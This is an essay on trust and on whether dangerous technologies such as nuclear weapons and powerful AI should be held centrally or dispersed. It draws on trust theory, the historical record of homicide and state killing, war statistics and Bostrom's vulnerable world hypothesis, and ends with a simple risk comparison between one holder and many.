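# Trust and the control of dangerous technologies by governments and developers

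## What it means to hand over control of a dangerous technology

Many independent parties or very few can control a dangerous technology, and each arrangement exposes people to a different danger. Nuclear weapons are the most familiar case. Nearly every state has joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises five members (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) as nuclear-weapon states, and all other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Two neighbours that keep this promise are safer from each other, since neither has to fear a nuclear attack by the other or race to match its arsenal. But both are more exposed to the states that kept their weapons, because neither can answer a nuclear threat with one of its own.

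Whether the neighbours have chosen well depends largely on how the armed states behave afterwards, which the neighbours can't know when they decide. If those states use their arsenals only to deter attack, the neighbours have escaped one danger and lost little. But if one of them uses its arsenal to demand territory or obedience, the neighbours have given up their strongest means of refusing. A government faces much the same choice when it considers legally allowing only one company or agency to build the most capable AI systems. Fewer parties could then misuse such systems, but that one could do more damage because nobody else would have comparable means to resist it.

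A holder is a person, company, state or international body that controls a dangerous technology. Handing over control means giving up one's own access to the technology, or one's say over it, to another holder, even if nothing physical is transferred. A state that never builds a bomb it could have built has handed over control, and so have citizens who leave decisions about their country's arsenal to its government. Control is central when one holder, or very few, control a technology and keep it from others, and dispersed when many independent holders have it. This is a matter of degree. A world with five nuclear powers has more central control than a world with fifty, and less than one in which a single international body owns every warhead. Dispersed control still requires trust in every holder, since any one of them might turn out to be reckless.

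### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust in a holder is the belief, held with some degree of probability, that the holder will not abuse its position even when it could. Trustworthiness is a property of the holder, which has it if its competence, motives and constraints would justify that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes the same distinction, and says that trust can be justified by good evidence even though the other party turns out not to deserve it. A government may also make the opposite mistake, refusing to rely on a holder that would have behaved well and paying for a weapons programme it did not need.

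*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about workplaces, instead defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, on the expectation that this party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control it. The paper contrasts this with an older definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta, for whom trusting someone means thinking it probable enough that he will act helpfully, or at least harmlessly, to make cooperation worth considering. The 1995 definition has the merit that it requires something to be at stake. But a state deciding whether to give up a weapon needs an estimate on which to base its willingness, and a probability supplies one. Defining trust as a probability also lets us ask how high the estimate has to be, which is the question of minimum trust.

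Many philosophers think that a probability leaves out what matters most about trust. People rely on both alarm clocks and friends, but only a friend can betray them. Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, separates predictive trust, which is little more than a forecast, from affective trust, in which one party expects the other to treat its reliance as a reason to act well. This distinction probably describes friendship better than any probability could, but it is less pressing for nuclear arsenals. A state without nuclear weapons mostly wants to know how likely a nuclear power is to threaten it, and what it would be entitled to feel about the threat is a secondary concern.

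People trust others to do particular things. The political theorist Russell Hardin expresses this as "A trusts B to do X". A state may trust a nuclear power to guard its warheads against thieves but not to leave weaker neighbours alone.

Trust requires more than predictability. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a superior who always punishes the bearer of bad news. His staff can predict what he will do, and for that reason they will not risk telling him anything. People can also cooperate without trust. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. Similarly, two nuclear rivals can hold back without trusting each other because each expects retaliation, though they rely on their own weapons rather than a third party to punish an attack. A state that gives up its weapons while its rival keeps them loses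 this assurance, because it can no longer retaliate, and it must find something else to replace it.

### Competence, motive and constraint

Judging whether a holder will abuse its position involves separate judgements about its competence, its motives and the rules that bind it. Mayer and colleagues list ability, benevolence and integrity as the qualities that make a party trustworthy, which covers competence and motives well but hardly covers the rules at all.

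"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" calls competence "ability" and treats it as specific to a domain. A first-rate analyst may be bad at dealing with an important customer. Similarly, an agency that builds reliable warheads may be bad at recognising a false alarm, and a company that trains powerful AI models may be bad at protecting them from theft. Such mistakes can harm the people who handed over control as much as deliberate abuse can.

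Benevolence and integrity both concern motive. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the trusting party for reasons other than profit. Integrity is adherence to principles which that party finds acceptable, so a firm that pursues profit at all costs does not have integrity just because it does so consistently. Someone can be benevolent towards one party and still lack integrity. Mayer and colleagues imagine a manager who cheats other people but is generous to one favoured employee, and they question how long she can count on him. An ally of an unscrupulous nuclear power might have the same doubt. They also propose that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship, when third parties can report on a stranger's principles, and that benevolence matters more as direct experience accumulates. They leave this proposition for others to test. If they are right, a handover to a new holder would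 have to rest mainly on the holder's reputation.

Hardin argued that to trust people is to believe they have reasons of their own to look after one's interests, chiefly a wish to keep the relationship going. They need not be kind or principled. This view, which he called encapsulated interest, is appealing for states and companies because outsiders can often judge their interests more easily than their intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the account describes only reliability: an employer who treats the women on his staff decently so that he can keep daydreaming about them satisfies it, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew why. A more practical difficulty is that handing over a dangerous technology can weaken the interest that made the handover look safe, because how much a holder values a relationship depends on what the other party can still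 offer or withhold. A company that needs a government's licences has reason to keep that government content, but a holder whose technology had made it independent of everyone else would have much less.

Constraint covers laws, inspections, divided authority and the threat of punishment. Mayer and colleagues place such controls outside trust because they permit cooperation by removing vulnerability, and many philosophers agree that beyond some point, the more one party monitors another, the less it trusts. Counting constraint towards a holder's trustworthiness is therefore odd, but this would be a serious problem only if constraints were ever complete. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002) that they never are. Auditors check accounts and police investigate crimes, but someone has to trust the auditors and the police, and adding more checks never fully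 removes that need. An inspector can miss a hidden store of plutonium, and a court may be unable to enforce its ruling against the only armed party. Constraints can therefore reduce how much others have to rely on trust, but they can't eliminate that reliance.

### Placing trust well

More trust is not necessarily better. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says she aims for more trust in the trustworthy and none in the untrustworthy. The savers who gave their money to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much. Annette Baier went further in her Tanner Lectures, arguing that where the common enterprise is evil, the trust that makes it run smoothly is evil too, and decent people will want to destroy it. A campaign to raise public confidence in the holder of a dangerous technology would do harm if the holder did not deserve it.

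People place trust well when they can check what the holder of a technology tells them. For O'Neill, that means specific claims from an identifiable source that people can question, and she doubts that publishing large amounts of information helps. She regards deception as the main threat to trust and is less concerned about secrecy. This distinction is useful here because the holder of a bomb design has good reason to keep the design secret but no comparable reason to lie about how many bombs it has built.

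Behaviour is often better evidence of trust than answers to pollsters, as O'Neill also points out, but only where people have alternatives. Someone who mistrusts the tap water can boil it, but nobody can opt out of living under a nuclear arsenal, so a public that carries on as usual under one has shown neither trust nor mistrust. In his 2023 talk *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier notes that people say they trust the local police when they in fact have no choice but to entrust themselves to them, because there is no other force in town. He expects people to be in the same position with AI systems and the companies behind them.

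### Who hands over control to whom

The relationship between citizens and their government is the oldest in which these problems arise. Hardin held that most citizens of a large modern society cannot trust their government, because they cannot know enough about the interests of the people who run it. Faulkner replies that they can hold officials to an expectation of decent conduct without calculating anyone's interests. Möllering (2013), in *Trust without knowledge?*, grants that trust in government may be overrated but considers it an overstatement to call such trust impossible or unnecessary. The political scientist Margaret Levi (2022), in *Trustworthy Government*, argues more practically that citizens should rely on institutional arrangements that make officials serve them, and that a government that proves competent and fair will then earn willing compliance. After handing over control,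 citizens can still put pressure on their government by several means, including votes, lawsuits and refusal to comply.

A government can write the law on a dangerous technology, but the company that developed the technology usually knows more about it. Schneier assumes that corporations behave as badly as the law and their reputations allow, so he wants governments to regulate the companies that control AI systems, with penalties large enough to change their behavior. He argues for this assumption but gives no data. It may be too harsh on some firms, though a legislator drafting a rule for all of them could reasonably start from it. Regulation is harder when a government has come to depend on a developer's products, because it may hesitate to impose the penalties it has written.

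Rival states have no common court or police force, and they mostly doubt each other's motives. A state that wants only security may buy the same missiles as one bent on conquest. An international body raises a different worry. Its only army and laboratories are those its members give it, and its members may include the rivals it is meant to restrain. It cannot stop a state that cheats without enough of these resources, but if it has enough to stop anyone, whoever gains control of the body gains them too.

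### Two meanings of "precondition"

The claim that trust is a precondition for central control can mean two things. On a trust-first reading, the parties must believe in the good faith of whoever will control the technology before they hand anything over, and no treaty or inspection body can make up for the lack of that belief. On an institutions-first reading, rules and checks can make a handover safe enough to begin even when the parties trust each other very little.

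O'Neill's regress of guardians is part of the case for putting trust first, because an inspectorate reassures only those who have some confidence in the inspectors. Faulkner adds that a society without any trust could hardly manage simple exchange, since nobody would risk handing over goods or payment first. He also warns, drawing partly on O'Neill, that mechanisms meant to make people predictable can damage existing affective trust.

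Cook, Hardin and Levi, in *Cooperation Without Trust?*, argue that a society can function well without much trust. Business partners can trade without trusting each other if they know that the state will enforce their contract, and an employer can give great responsibility to a worker whose conduct it monitors. Distrust may even help, because it prompts people to build safeguards. The idea has a long history in constitutional thought. David Hume's maxim was that anyone designing a government should assume every man is a knave. Farrant and Paganelli regard it as the classic statement of worst-case thinking in political economy. James Madison, in a passage that the Volcker Alliance's *Can Governments Earn Our Trust?* reproduces, wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself.

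The commercial examples do not carry over easily to nuclear weapons, because no power can enforce a treaty between nuclear rivals the way a state enforces a contract. Madison's order of steps is also little comfort to a country that has already disarmed if the holder is never obliged to control itself.

If trust has to come first, agreements between distrustful parties should fail to start, or collapse at the first strain, however good the inspection. If institutions can substitute for trust at first, such parties should sometimes manage a limited handover, and any trust should develop afterwards, as the record of compliance lengthens. Institutions might also reduce the trust that a handover needs but still require some. How much they reduce it would then depend on how quickly outsiders can detect an abuse and whether they can still reverse it.

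## Whether a state monopoly on force reduces violence

A state has a monopoly on force when it successfully claims to be the only legitimate user of violence in its territory. Citizens leave force to the state, giving up private armies and revenge, and in return they expect to be safer from one another. Such monopolies are centuries old, so they offer a longer record of central control than any modern technology.

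### The argument for a single holder of force

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argued that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of others. Someone with no wish to attack his neighbour still has reason to strike first, because the neighbour may be reasoning the same way and whoever waits may be killed. Hobbes called this motive diffidence and listed it with competition and the desire for glory as a principal cause of quarrel. Better morals would not remove it as long as people cannot read each other's intentions. Hobbes's remedy was for everyone to surrender the use of force to a sovereign strong enough to punish any attacker, so that nobody needs to strike first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has extended this reasoning to technologies that might let a few people destroy a civilisation.

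Hobbes thought that people suffer less even under a bad ruler than in a civil war, and that a king has no reason to ruin subjects whose wealth and strength are also his own. But in his theory, subjects make their covenant only with one another. The sovereign promises them nothing, so they cannot accuse him of breaking his word. John Locke later objected that people who accepted such terms would be protecting themselves from polecats and foxes by submitting to lions.

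In *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Max Weber defined the state by this monopoly. Under it, a householder may still hit a burglar, but only because the law permits it. Weber was describing modern states and did not claim that the monopoly made them peaceful. He also assumed nothing about rulers' motives, so a cruel government counts as a state if its claim to the monopoly succeeds, which requires that people largely accept that claim.

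The sociologist Norbert Elias argued in the 1930s that such monopolies changed how people behaved. As European kings gathered force into their own hands, warrior nobles lost their military role and became courtiers, who advanced by tact and planning. Other classes gradually copied their manners. Trade also encouraged restraint, because losing one's temper does more harm to someone who depends on many strangers. Over generations, Elias thought, control imposed from outside became self-control. His theory depends on a ruler strong enough to tame the nobles and a state stable enough for new habits to form, but it explains little about how the ruler then uses that force.

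The economist Mancur Olson asked in 1993 why a ruler with a monopoly on force would do anything but steal. A roving bandit takes everything, because the next bandit will take whatever he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps rivals out can return for next year's harvest. If farmers who expect to lose 90 per cent of their grain grow only 10 sacks, and farmers who expect to lose half grow 60, the settled bandit collects 9 sacks at the higher rate and 30 at the lower. Greed alone therefore leads him to take a smaller share and to protect the farmers from other thieves. This holds only if the ruler expects to stay in power and lives off what his subjects produce. Olson stressed that an autocrat who expects to fall soon has reason to seize whatever he can. A ruler who lives off an oil field also has less need of productive subjects.

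The psychologist Steven Pinker combined these ideas in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He estimated that war killed about 524 people per 100,000 each year in societies without states, far more than in most states, and he credited governments with suppressing raids and feuds at first and ordinary murder later. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson objected that Pinker's archaeological evidence came disproportionately from unusually violent sites. Pinker treats the state as a largely impartial third party that punishes aggressors. He grants that the first states often freed people from feuds but left them under tyrants, and he regards restraining rulers as a second problem that much of the world has still not solved.

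### Six centuries of European homicide

Homicide records are the best long-run test of whether people became less dangerous to one another under states. *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime* (Eisner 2003) combines about 390 estimates of premodern European homicide rates, taken from more than ninety publications, with national statistics for ten countries. Historians had compiled the early figures from coroners' inquests, court records and lists of banished killers. In London, for example, royal justices recorded 145 homicides over the twenty-five years to 1278, or about six a year. The city had perhaps 40,000 people, so the annual rate was about 15 per 100,000. Eisner's average rates fall steeply after the fifteenth century.

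| Period | Average homicides per 100,000 people a year | Number of local estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 13th–14th centuries | 32 | 76 |
| 15th century | 41 | 25 |
| 16th century | 19 | 76 |
| 17th century | 11 | 107 |
| 18th century | 3.2 | 65 |
| 19th century | 2.6 | mostly national statistics |
| 20th century | 1.4 | national statistics |

Any single early figure is doubtful, and within one century the highest estimates are typically about ten times the lowest. But the errors would have to be enormous to produce a decline this large. Early courts missed many killings (in Amsterdam perhaps only one in ten led to a suspect's trial), so the real decline was probably steeper. Modern medicine explains some of the decline. In mid-nineteenth-century New York, about half of all homicide victims survived the first day, and modern doctors could have saved most of those. Yet doctors made little difference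 before the late nineteenth century, and most of the decline had happened by then. Eisner has since estimated the homicide rate at about 100 per 100,000 in fourteenth-century Oxford and 20 to 25 in London and York, according to the Independent on Saturday's *Medieval England’s murder hot spots revealed in new ‘killer map’* (2025). London's rate in 2023 was about 1.2.

The decline in homicide matches the growth of state coercion less well. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government, and in England, which had few soldiers and little bureaucracy. Some Italian cities employed one policeman for every 145 to 800 inhabitants, a large force for the time, and remained violent. Late sixteenth-century Rome had between 30 and 70 homicides per 100,000. Eisner concludes that falling homicide corresponds more to integration based on trust than to control based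 on coercion. Northern Europeans increasingly accepted the state as legitimate, while a deep rift separated southern Europeans from the authorities.

Weber defined the state by its successful claim to decide which violence is legitimate, and that definition may fit this record better than a count of policemen. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher named Welti Oechen stabbed another butcher who had insulted his family. The judges called it an honourable manslaughter, and Oechen paid a fine to the dead man's relatives and went on living respectably. Over the next two centuries, judges across much of Europe began treating such killings as crimes rather than matters for families to settle. Nobles also came to commit a smaller share of the violence. The state's claim was therefore succeeding even where it had few police. But Protestantism, schooling and commerce spread during the same centuries,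 and the homicide figures alone cannot separate their effects from the state's.

### Experiments with a ruler and without one

An experiment can separate the effect of introducing a ruler from the effects of other changes, such as schooling and the Reformation. In *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, Duffy and Kim (2003) had groups of ten students choose in each of thirty rounds whether to be producers or predators, under neutral labels. Producers split their time between making goods and guarding them, and predators lived off what they could take. If *p* is the fraction of the group who are predators and *d* is the fraction of time that producers spend on defence, a group of *N* people produces *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Guarding goods discourages theft but leaves less to steal or to keep. Duffy and Kim set the payoffs so that stealing earned more than producing unless producers'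 average time on defence was more than 3.4 times their average time on production. No producer could set these averages alone.

The theory predicted that without a ruler seven of the ten students would become predators, with each predator earning $0.60 a round and each producer $0.41. In other sessions an eleventh student acted as ruler. Before the others made their choices, the ruler announced how much time every producer had to spend on defence. The best choice was 80 per cent, which made stealing unprofitable and allowed everyone to earn $1.20. The students behaved much as predicted. In the last ten rounds, an average of slightly more than seven players were predators without a ruler, compared with 0.57 with one. In one session without a ruler, everyone became a predator in two separate rounds, so nobody produced anything in those rounds.

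Even so, defence was expensive. Under the same payoff formula, each member of a group that neither stole nor stood guard would have earned $6.00. The students who ruled noticed this and tried lowering the defence requirement to 70 per cent, but then between four and eight players became predators. There were only three sessions of each kind. A more serious limitation is that the ruler always earned exactly what a producer earned, so Duffy and Kim had built Olson's incentive into the design. They showed that an authority whose interests match those of its subjects can stop predation, but left the study of rulers who maximise their own welfare to later research.

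Baldassarri and Grossman (2011), in *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans*, varied how the authority gained its position. They divided 1,543 farmers from 50 cooperatives in Uganda into groups of about ten. Each farmer received ten coins, worth about half a day's wage, and decided anonymously how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally, so a farmer got back about a fifth of each coin he or she contributed. Some groups played this way throughout. After two rounds, the other groups got a monitor who could spend one coin to take three from a farmer. The monitor was chosen by lottery in some of these groups and elected by the farmers in a secret ballot in the rest.

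Farmers contributed on average 15 per cent more under a monitor chosen by lottery than with no monitor, and 25 per cent more under an elected one. The gap appeared in the first round with a monitor, before any monitor had punished anyone. Elected monitors did not punish clearly more often than the others when contributions were similar, so the extra cooperation probably came from the farmers' greater willingness to defer to someone they had chosen. Baldassarri and Grossman assigned farmers to the groups at random, so they have evidence of cause and effect that the homicide historians lack. But they measured contributions to a pot rather than violence, and their monitors lost a coin each time they punished and had nothing to gain by it.

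Rulers who can profit from punishment seem to do worse. A review, *Punishment*, describes a Liberian experiment in which leaders' punishments increased cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee, and not when they benefited from punishing. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that greed makes a ruler useful. Olson's bandit does good only because he cannot get rich quickly at his subjects' expense, and a power to fine them gives him a way to do so.

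People will sometimes create such an authority voluntarily. Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016), in *Building the Leviathan*, let participants transfer their power to punish to others. Groups sustained cooperation this way, although punishment by equals had failed. Cooperative people who did not want to punish gave their power to those who were willing to. However, Eriksson and Strimling (2012), in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, found that groups of uncooperative people cooperated when the experimenters imposed rules and heavy penalties, but not when members could vote on the rules. The groups that most need an authority may therefore be the least able to agree on one. *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* (2012) tested Robert Nozick's ideas about how private protective associations might arise, and found that letting people band together did not increase cooperation and may have worsened conflict.

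### Legitimacy and homicide

Outside the laboratory, the evidence that legitimacy matters is correlational. Eisner reports that the historian Randolph Roth found that the large fall in homicide in New England between 1630 and 1800 tracked growing Protestant and racial solidarity among the colonists, who were fighting the region's native inhabitants and the French. The fall did not track improvements in courts, policing or economic conditions. If Roth is right, the trust that made colonists safer from one another grew out of fighting other groups.

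In *American Homicide* (2009), Roth extended the argument to the rest of American history. He found that murders among unrelated adults rose when people lost confidence in their government and its officials, and fell when confidence returned. The period from the early 1960s to 1980 fits this pattern, since trust in the federal government collapsed while the homicide rate roughly doubled. But the pattern is a poor match for later decades. By 2014 fewer than a quarter of Americans told pollsters that they trusted the federal government most of the time, yet the homicide rate was near its lowest in half a century. Trust in government therefore cannot be the only factor that affects the homicide rate.

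Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion as Roth's history. In *Do legitimate polities have fewer homicides?*, Nivette and Eisner (2013) found that, across 65 nations, more legitimate states had fewer homicides after controlling for other known predictors. Their measure of legitimacy combined how far a state obeys its own laws, how far its values match its citizens' values, and how far citizens' behaviour shows consent to it. *The Belief in State Legitimacy and Homicide* reports a similar relationship across 86 countries when legitimacy is defined by what people believe about their state, and *Police legitimacy and homicide* reports one for police legitimacy across 100 countries.

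However, murder may itself destroy confidence in a government that fails to prevent it, and a country's wealth or history may affect both its murder rate and that confidence. Huebert and Brown (2018) found in *Due Process and Homicide* that states which follow due process have less crime, but they described their causal claims as minimal because crime also affects how states fight it. They also report that most cross-national studies find the highest homicide rates in hybrid regimes and the lowest in both democracies and authoritarian states, so an authoritarian government can apparently keep private violence low without democratic consent.

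### People killed by their own governments

Official homicide statistics do not include a government's own massacres. In *Death by Government* (1994), the political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments killed 169 million people between 1900 and 1987 through democide, his word for a government's intentional killing of unarmed people. That was more than four times the number who died in battle. He attributed about 62 million deaths to the Soviet Union, 35 million to communist China and 21 million to Nazi Germany. He later raised his total for the century to 262 million, mainly by counting the famine of Mao's Great Leap Forward as murder and increasing his estimate of colonial deaths.

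Rummel's totals are probably much too high. He collected published estimates for each episode and chose a figure between the lowest and highest, which gives weight to careless guesses as well as careful counts. In 2004 Tomislav Dulić checked Rummel's work on Yugoslavia and found that it relied on poor sources and greatly overestimated the killings under Tito. Rummel replied that errors about one country could not overturn a worldwide pattern. But his Soviet figures have a similar problem. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin. In 2011 the historian Timothy Snyder, drawing on research in archives that opened after the Soviet collapse, estimated that Stalin's regime deliberately killed about six million civilians, or nine million if foreseeable deaths from deportation, hunger and the camps are included.

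The difference between types of government is more certain than the totals. Rummel attributed about 138 million of the 169 million deaths he estimated to totalitarian governments and about two million to democracies, which killed most of their victims abroad. The gap would still be wide if his totalitarian figure were several times too high. Many mass killings happen during wars and revolutions, when a ruler's monopoly is in doubt, and a defender of Hobbes might cite this in reply. But Stalin's terror of 1937–38 and the Great Leap famine both came when the government faced no serious armed rival at home. Their victims had no means of resistance, and rebels fear being left in the same position when they disarm after a civil war.

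### War between states

Hobbes's argument gives no reason to expect peace between states, which have no sovereign above them. He compared kings to gladiators with their weapons pointed at one another. Pinker nevertheless claimed that war had declined too, especially after 1945. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, tested this on 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, including mass killings under Stalin and Mao. A few enormous events dominate such data. The Second World War alone accounts for about 73 million deaths in their middle estimate, so an average over decades without such a war understates the danger. Cirillo and Taleb estimated that the true average toll of a conflict is at least 1.5 times the average in the historical record.

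Cirillo and Taleb also found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years. The wars appeared to occur at random, at a constant average rate. If so, seventy years without a large war do not make the next year any safer. The results held when they allowed for errors in the death tolls and for missing conflicts. They also dispute Pinker's practice of scaling past deaths up to today's population, which makes old wars look larger, but they found no decline even after doing the same. They restated their conclusion in a chapter of *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020).

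The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019), finding no downward trend over two centuries in how deadly wars become once they start, though states did start fewer conflicts after the Cold War ended. These objections show that the statistics don't prove a decline, but the danger may still have changed. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before it stood out statistically from earlier fluctuations. Even if nuclear deterrence or trade did make great wars rarer after 1945, the death tolls could not yet show it.

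### Total violence

Pinker did count killing by states. He used a figure of about 180 million deaths in the twentieth century from war, genocide, purges and man-made famine, or roughly 60 per 100,000 people a year. That is far below his figure of 524 for societies without states. His own figures therefore still support his claim about the very long run, but that claim depends on the prehistoric evidence that Ferguson disputes.

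Snyder estimated that Nazi Germany deliberately killed about 11 million noncombatants. Adding the six million killed under Stalin brings the total to 17 million. Spread over the twentieth century and an average European population of roughly 550 million, that is about 30 deaths per 100,000 people a year. Eisner's average homicide rate for the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries was 32. Two governments therefore killed enough people to offset nearly all of the fall in private murder since then, even without counting the soldiers who died in the world wars. Medieval rulers and armies also killed civilians, whom the homicide rate leaves out. Total violence in Europe may therefore still have fallen, but the homicide figures alone are not enough to establish this.

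State killing was also more concentrated in time and place than private murder. Medieval homicide was a steady risk in most European towns, whereas most of the 17 million died within about fifteen years, in the lands that Hitler and Stalin ruled or invaded. Sweden and the Soviet Union both had a monopoly on force in 1937. Scandinavia's homicide rate in that period was about 0.6 per 100,000 people a year. The Soviet security police shot some 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, or about 200 per 100,000 a year.

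## How trustworthy a single holder has to be

A state with a monopoly on force may keep the peace or commit mass murder. People deciding whether to give a single holder that monopoly therefore need to know how trustworthy it must be for them to benefit. That depends on how dangerous their lives would be otherwise. People in a country with little private violence have little reason to accept a ruler who might turn murderous, but people in a world where anyone could destroy a city might reasonably accept a much greater risk of that.

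### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey (partly harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but in this history anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass. A government might close every physics department, but students would still work out the secret and foreign scientists would discover it independently. The police could not collect every piece of glass either. Bostrom thinks a few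 people in any large population would use the method, out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what would happen.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. States cannot watch people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime in advance, and no authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, with many acting largely from self-interest and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", willing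 to destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would be an example of what Nick Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. The more damage each use of a technology does, the harder it can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

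In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful states have strong incentives to do the damage. During the Cold War, missile submarines gave each superpower a way to retaliate after a surprise attack. If submarines had been easy to track, the side that struck first might have escaped almost unharmed, so each side would have been afraid to wait. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster. This would happen if ordinary carbon emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20 degrees rather than about three.

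Bostrom's Type-0 vulnerability is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Nine years earlier, physicists had relied on a calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and the calculation was correct. Central control offers little protection against this kind of error, since a single holder can miscalculate too.

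### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom first considers gentler remedies. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible, and permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. Governments and scientists could delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but if attack remains easier than defence, this only buys time.

Bostrom also suggests that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would require one willing user or many thousands. Halving the number prevents disaster only if the number required is more than half the present total but no more than the whole of it. If the number required could fall anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, the chance that it falls in this range is between 5 and 10 per cent.

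He concludes that a general defence would need two things that no government now has. The first is preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software searches the recordings for suspicious activity, and officers respond to alarms. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. The second is global governance strong enough to stop states from using weapons of mass destruction. A world authority might order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors, or it might keep an arsenal of its own in case someone rebuilt one. Some dangers would require both policing and global governance. For example, if one release of a germ could kill billions, a single state that refused to monitor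 its citizens would endanger everyone else.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He does not claim that the world should build these systems of policing and global governance, and he gives no verdict on the overall balance of arguments. He admits to saying almost nothing about the systems' drawbacks, which he considers well known, but he does warn that a world government would be a single point of failure. He also observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's capacity to tax, conscript and spread propaganda, so stronger domestic control could make war worse if nothing restrained the states.

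### Comparing many holders with one

The paper does not estimate how reliable a single holder would have to be, but a simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Its numbers are illustrative. Suppose that *N* independent holders have a dangerous technology and that each has a probability *p* of causing harm *D* in any given year. One holder gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The yearly risk that at least one of them causes the harm is therefore

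1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each of 10,000 holders independently has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing the technology, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent. For a million holders, it is about 63 per cent. Bostrom makes the general point that when many people could each take some step independently, the probability that someone takes it tends towards one as their number grows.

Now suppose that the 10,000 holders hand control to a single holder, which has a yearly chance *q* of abusing its position and would then do harm *C*. The expected harm each year is *q* × *C*, compared with about 1 per cent of *D* before the handover. If *C* equals *D*, the single holder is safer only if *q* is below about 1 per cent, so the minimum trust is about 99 per cent. If *C* is ten times *D*, *q* must be below about 0.1 per cent, and the minimum trust rises to about 99.9 per cent. The holder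 has to meet this standard every year, and even at 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one abuse in a century is nearly 10 per cent.

*C* will often be larger than *D*. A lone attacker has to work against the police, the army and the hospitals, whereas a government that abuses its position may command all three.

The twentieth century gives a very crude estimate of *q* for powerful states. Counting eight great powers over a hundred years, and treating the governments of Hitler, Stalin and Mao as three abuses, gives three in 800 years of government, or just under 0.4 per cent a year. A holder with that record would be safe enough if *C* equalled *D* but not if *C* were ten times *D*. Another historian would choose different powers and abuses, and none of these governments ruled the whole world, so the figure shows only that neither threshold is absurd.

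### Leaks, linked failures and permanent abuse

The calculation assumes that nobody else keeps the technology after the handover. If 1,000 of the original 10,000 holders kept it, and they were no more dangerous than the rest, a yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would remain and the limit on *q* would fall only from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent. But people who evade a ban are probably more dangerous than average. Maxwell Tabarrok, in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (2022), points out that a ban on enriching uranium with lasers would stop companies such as General Electric and Hitachi, which want to make reactor fuel, but would have much less effect on North Korea or Iran. If the 1,000 evaders were ten times as dangerous as the average holder, they would account for all of the original 1 per cent risk. The handover would then remove none of that risk and would add the risk of abuse by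 the new holder.

The holder can also lose control to people inside it, since any government consists of many people. Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build a bomb four years after the United States did, although Bostrom cites an estimate that it would have taken another year or two without them. During the August 1991 coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters at one point had all three briefcases that controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal.

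The formula also treats the holders' failures as independent. If all 10,000 relied on the same defective safety device, disasters would be rarer than the formula predicts, but many would happen at once. One disaster can lead to another. Bostrom expects that a first nuclear attack by an individual would give many more people the idea.

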